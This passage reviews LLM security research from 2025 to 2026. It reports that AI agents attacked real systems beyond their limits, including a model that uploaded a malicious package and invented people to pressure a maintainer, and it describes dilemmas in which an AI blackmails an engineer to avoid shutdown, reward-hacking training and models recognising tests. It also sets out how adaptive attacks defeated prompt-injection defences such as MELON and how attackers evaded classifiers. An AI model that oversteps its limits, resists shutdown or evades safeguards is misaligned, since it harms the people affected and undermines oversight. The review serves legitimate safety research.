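The four attacks all followed the same cycle of proposing text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. The first used gradients. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding its better attempts. In the third, which the team called search, a language model rewrote promising attempts using feedback from the target. The fourth used more than 500 people, who took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. In keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, the reinforcement-learning attacker received the part of each paper that explained how the defence worked.

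Most of the twelve papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues got success rates above 90% against most of the defences. The table gives some of their results for AI agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in simulated office and travel tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of one fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
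| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% |

The two attack columns count successes differently. The fixed attack used a single standard wording, while the search had up to 800 tries at each scenario and counted as successful if any of them worked. Some of the gap comes from these extra tries, but the search rarely needed all 800. In the scenarios where it beat Spotlighting, it typically needed 14 tries. PIGuard gave more protection, but agents using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

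Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the tool output. On another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about this check. With a full description of MELON, it soon found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

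The choice of defences limits the result. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. They also tested each model in a simulation, where nobody would notice and block a persistent attacker. They did not try to measure how much harder a defence makes an attack, and said that filters were still useful against unskilled attackers.

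### Programs against people

In 2025, people were still better than automated search at finding failures in language models, although a short program could find failures in image classifiers far better than any person. Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants' results with those of the automated search on 29 scenarios used for both. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

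The contest compared up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expected the search to do much better if they ran it several times. The results show that the search missed failures that people could find, but not that a typical person was better at finding them.

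The per-attempt figures look very different. On one task, 0.4% of the contestants' submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON in place, compared with 11.1% without it. A developer could cite this as a large improvement, but it would be less discouraging to an attacker who can make several hundred attempts.

Programs have also begun to work out why a particular defence is weak. This was a job for experts, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted in 2020 that anyone could automate it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of published defences against adversarial examples and had the agents try to break the defences. They reported that their best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises, but 37% of those from real research projects.

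Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the language model's attacks in the 29-scenario comparison, and much stronger models have come out since. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an effort to train an agent that can stand in for a human red-teamer, someone who attacks a system on its developer's behalf to find its failures. The agent is supposed to handle unfamiliar targets, vary its methods and keep to the limits of a realistic attack. Those are the right aims, but only a new contest against skilled people, with equal time and information, would show whether programs have caught up with them.

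Even an automated attacker that usually succeeds could miss some kinds of attack. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another such program, points out that most automated attackers are rewarded for each success or for succeeding in few tries. Neither reward favours trying different kinds of attack. A test that omits a whole technique can make a defence look stronger than it is, however well the program adapts the techniques it does use.

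Automated attackers can also exploit mistakes in their own scoring, much as a chatbot in training can exploit its reward model. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing about the defence. The team checked every reported success by hand.

### Is the field making progress?

Carlini and Tramèr, with Rando and Zhang, turned the Vienna warning into a formal argument in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argued that researchers had moved on from a simple unsolved problem to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

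Success is harder to judge for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier, which succeeds if a small change to the image produces the wrong label. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, which is a matter of judgement, and even people can struggle to tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work. Limiting how much an attacker can change the prompt also makes little sense, because a model should not give those instructions whatever the prompt. Researchers therefore let attackers write anything, which leaves no agreed way to compare attacks.

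Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues noted that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can also get a nearly perfect score, because it blocks the answers the judge would mark as harmful, and the judge fails to detect the harmful answers it lets through. Companies also change their models without announcement, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

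The paper gives several opposing views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked them to do in 2018. Rando and colleagues see value in demonstrating real dangers, but for scientific progress they prefer small problems with exact rules. They argue that researchers who cannot solve those have little hope of solving the vaguer ones. That does not always follow, since a company can sometimes avoid a hard problem in practice, for example by not giving a model access to anything worth stealing.

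Rando and colleagues argued that an attacker can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, so the model would have to detect a harmful purpose that isn't apparent from any single question. They were replying to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image classification errors, because a chatbot should never explain how to make a bomb, whereas a classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others.

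Their title is stronger than their text. They accept that newer models may well be harder to attack and that developers may be making progress on average-case failures, but they see barely any progress on the worst case. Nasr and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that newer models are harder to attack. When the models had no added defence, the search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario and typically needed 13 tries, but it beat OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in only 75% of scenarios and typically needed 58.

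How much this matters depends on the harm. A fraudster will give up if an attack costs more than it brings in, so making attacks slower and more expensive protects against fraud. It protects much less against someone who wants help with a biological weapon and needs to succeed only once. Rando and colleagues also worried that companies were getting some of their protection from secrecy and complexity, which make it harder for outsiders to find the remaining flaws.

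### From pixels to wider harms

By the end of 2025, Carlini had largely stopped treating altered pictures as a practical danger. In *Are large language models worth it?*, an essay based on a conference talk, Carlini (2025) asked whether anyone really cared about making a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, the example he had used for years. He did not regret the work, which he thought had taught researchers a lot, but he now in effect agreed with Gilmer and colleagues about the practical threat.

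He had set out his wider concerns that March, in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) argued that language models could make fraud and surveillance cheap, put many people out of work and concentrate power. He still worried about attacks on models, because companies were starting to let models take actions. For example, a criminal might trick a model that reviews loan applications into approving thousands of fraudulent ones.

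He also thought that ending jailbreaks would not end misuse. Someone can ask a model to find a flaw in a program and say that they want to repair it, and the model has no way to check. A model that refused every request that might contribute to some harm would refuse nearly everything. This kind of misuse requires no adversarial example, so a model could pass every jailbreak test and still help someone who lied about their purpose.

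Both essays are more cautious about misalignment, meaning an AI that consistently acts to cause harm. In March, Carlini judged human extinction less likely than the other dangers and expected the others to come first. He hoped that measures against them would prepare people for worse dangers. He acknowledged that this plan would fail if AI went from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, or if governments did not respond to the earlier harms.

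In November he wrote that he mostly disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone, but he urged researchers to answer it with scientific arguments instead of dismissing it as science fiction. By then he was spending about half his time on risks he would once have dismissed that way. His examples were measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and preventing jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, both of which concern people misusing AI. He wrote that he did not know how to do effective research on misalignment.

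## Red-teaming and safeguards in practice, 2022 to 2026

While Carlini and Tramèr were breaking other researchers' defences, AI companies were recruiting people to attack their own products. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to the 1960s, when the US military ran simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. Security teams later used it on computer networks, and in 2022 two research groups tried it on chatbots on a large scale.

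In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for another. A classifier then checked the replies for offensive text and flagged tens of thousands. The method tested far more questions than people could write by hand, but it could find only offensive text that the classifier could detect.

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used human attackers instead. They released 38,961 of the attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Among models trained on people's ratings to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to attack than smaller ones. The three other kinds of model they tested did not become harder to attack with size.

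Both groups borrowed the security practice of deliberately looking for failures instead of sampling ordinary conversations. But a tally of harmful replies does not show whether any of them would have helped a real criminal, which the testers would have had to consider if they had used a threat model.

People outside the AI companies soon joined the red-teaming. Less than a year after ChatGPT came out, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. Companies also began paying bounties to outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and letting government institutes test models before release. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team worked from stated threat models and attacked whole products, not only the models inside them.

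As the practice spread, its meaning became vaguer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defined red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, and *STAR* (2024) adopted this definition. Almost any hostile test fits it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent cases and research and warned that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little. They accepted that companies might be using it well privately, but objected that the public definitions gave outsiders no way to know.

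*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a seemingly opposite complaint, that red-teaming in practice is too narrow and concentrates on technical flaws in models. Both complaints can be true, since a company can make a broad promise and then test only part of what it covers.

### Filters around the model

Red teams kept succeeding, so some developers stopped relying on the model itself to refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) put separate filters around the model. Its "constitution" is a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, in this case concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers used these rules to generate artificial examples and trained two classifiers on them, one to check the user's prompt and the other to check the model's answer as it appeared.

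Red-teamers spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the system to answer most of the forbidden requests in a subject. The filters increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made them hard to use in a commercial product.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in code words that seemed innocent to a filter that saw only the answer. Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one trick and 32% with another. The difference suggested that attackers could find other tricks that lowered the score less.

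Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of filters with a single filter that checks the answer together with the question. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's. Red-teamers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. Luck could explain some of that difference, because at the old rate 226,000 queries would produce about four such attacks on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

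The single filter needed about 50% more computation than the pair, so the team split the work into stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing, screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger filter. The staged system needed less than a fortieth of the single filter's computation and flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

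That is a strong result against the people who tried, but experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that it said produces universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems".

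### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A filter can stop only the attacks it recognises. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, proposed in 2025, instead assumes that some prompt injections will fool the model and limits what those injections can do.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a colleague the budget file mentioned in some meeting notes, and an outsider has planted an instruction in the notes to send the file elsewhere. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the file name and the colleague's address, fetches the file, and sends it. A second model extracts the name and address from the notes but cannot use any tools. The outsider's instruction therefore cannot add a step to the program.

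It might still cause the second model to return the wrong address. CaMeL labels every piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before each action. If the address came from notes that an outsider could edit, and its owner isn't allowed to see the budget, the system blocks the email or asks the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which may allow or forbid all email but cannot distinguish a legitimate message from one that sends out a stolen file.

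On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone must also write the rules about who may see what, and users who get too many requests for approval may start to click through them. CaMeL does not prevent hidden text from making a summary false, and it does not address jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Within these limits, its protection, unlike that of the filters, does not depend on how cleverly the hidden instruction is written.

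### How safeguards stood in 2026

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that AISI had jailbroken every leading system it tested, but that the time needed for some had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took about ten minutes.

FAR.AI, Adam Gleave's nonprofit, compared models from four companies in the week of 13 July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known tricks into 1,000 jailbreaks at random and another 500 with expert guidance. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, four on weapons and one on cyberattacks.

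| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The gap shows that safeguards make a difference, and that an attacker can switch to another model when one refuses. The zeros don't rule out working jailbreaks, because finding none in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The 67 tricks can form more than 100 million combinations, so if the draws were representative, as many as 300,000 working jailbreaks could remain.

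Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which had beaten most of the twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. With their fixed attacks, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either. Yet AISI had found one within six hours that April, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. OpenAI may have changed its safeguards between the two tests, and the testers may have defined "universal" differently. Even so, the contrast is a reason to treat the leaderboard as a minimum standard, as FAR.AI does.

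Gleave has become somewhat more hopeful about defences. The host of *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard, said he had been "fairly bearish" about them until recently.

### The jailbreak that took Claude offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with safeguards meant to keep users from exploiting its hacking skills. Within days, researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly bypassed them. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. CNAS called the ban the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

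In its defence, Anthropic distinguished universal jailbreaks, which can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards", from narrow ones, which get some forbidden information in specific circumstances. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, and that every safeguard in the industry has narrow ones. The company aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, and to catch successful attacks by monitoring use and keeping customers' data for 30 days.

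Anthropic said the reported method amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. It said a demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Carlini had described this difficulty the year before, noting that a model cannot check whether someone who asks about a flaw intends to fix it.

Administration officials gave a different account, saying that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. A commentary on Lawfare, a legal and security site, also criticized the company for dismissing the warning.

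How dangerous a jailbreak is depends on more than its breadth. A narrow jailbreak that yields a working recipe for a pathogen would be worse than a universal one that yields only information available in a library. CNAS proposed that officials also consider what the jailbreak unlocks, how many people could reproduce it, and whether it still works when the model carries out a long task. It noted that, according to Anthropic's documentation, AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer agent work. CNAS did not say how many kinds of request that jailbreak covered, so this does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement.

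A defence fails the security standard of the earlier image-classifier work if any attack within the threat model succeeds. Anthropic in effect argued that no company could release a model under that standard, and the results from AISI support that argument. Fable 5 was still offline on 26 June, though FAR.AI was able to test it in mid-July.

### Harm without an attacker

That summer, AI agents also attacked real systems without anyone tricking them into it. Anthropic examined four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

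In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. An earlier model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

Anthropic first disclosed three of these cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and regarded them as closer to operational mistakes, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. It later withdrew that judgement. When the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it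 continue and had been reckless about possible harm, but found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide.

Training may have contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where it could earn a high score by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not go as far. Alignment researchers had long worried about a similar pressure, in which training leads a model to find and exploit errors in the score.

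AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs involved Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking and allowed internet access to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

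*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident at AISI with simulated responses in place of the internet. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the code and edited the summary of earlier work that an agent relies on during a long job. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue. They also asked the model directly about the same situation.

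After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section prohibiting attacks, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would suffer.

The team then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. When Mythos 5 did not try, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to get an email account.

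### Would a red team have caught it?

Neither investigation tested what earlier red-teaming would have found, so the answer is an inference. Jailbreak testing would probably have missed the problem, because it checks whether a model refuses forbidden requests, and here the testers had asked for hacking and switched off the filters. Prompt injection tests check whether a model obeys hidden instructions, and there were none in this case. An interviewer would probably have been reassured, because Mythos 5 answered direct questions well.

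A red team of the kind Paul Christiano proposed, free to construct any believable situation, could have found this failure if it had thought of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether the internet was real. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never run such a test and that its checks before release "did not warn us". In the test it built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so finding the failure took no elaborate search once someone had thought of the situation. But such a test could not have shown how often the model would behave this way in ordinary work.

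Christiano's next step was to add each failure to the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can work poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of a set of fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.

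However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues called the method risky because it removes the warning sign and leaves most of the problem. The website developers had made a similar mistake when they kept filtering out a tester's latest attack.

Training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice lowered misbehaviour on the original test as much as the larger set of dilemmas had, with one twenty-eighth of the data. It also improved results on a broader assessment. The finding comes from older models and from tests that Anthropic designed, but it suggests that developers can do more with a discovered failure than train against copies of it.

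Claude models released after Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs in AISI's 100 scenarios. In Anthropic's reconstruction, two of those models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, so the rate depends heavily on the scenario. The newer models were also far more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of AISI's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.
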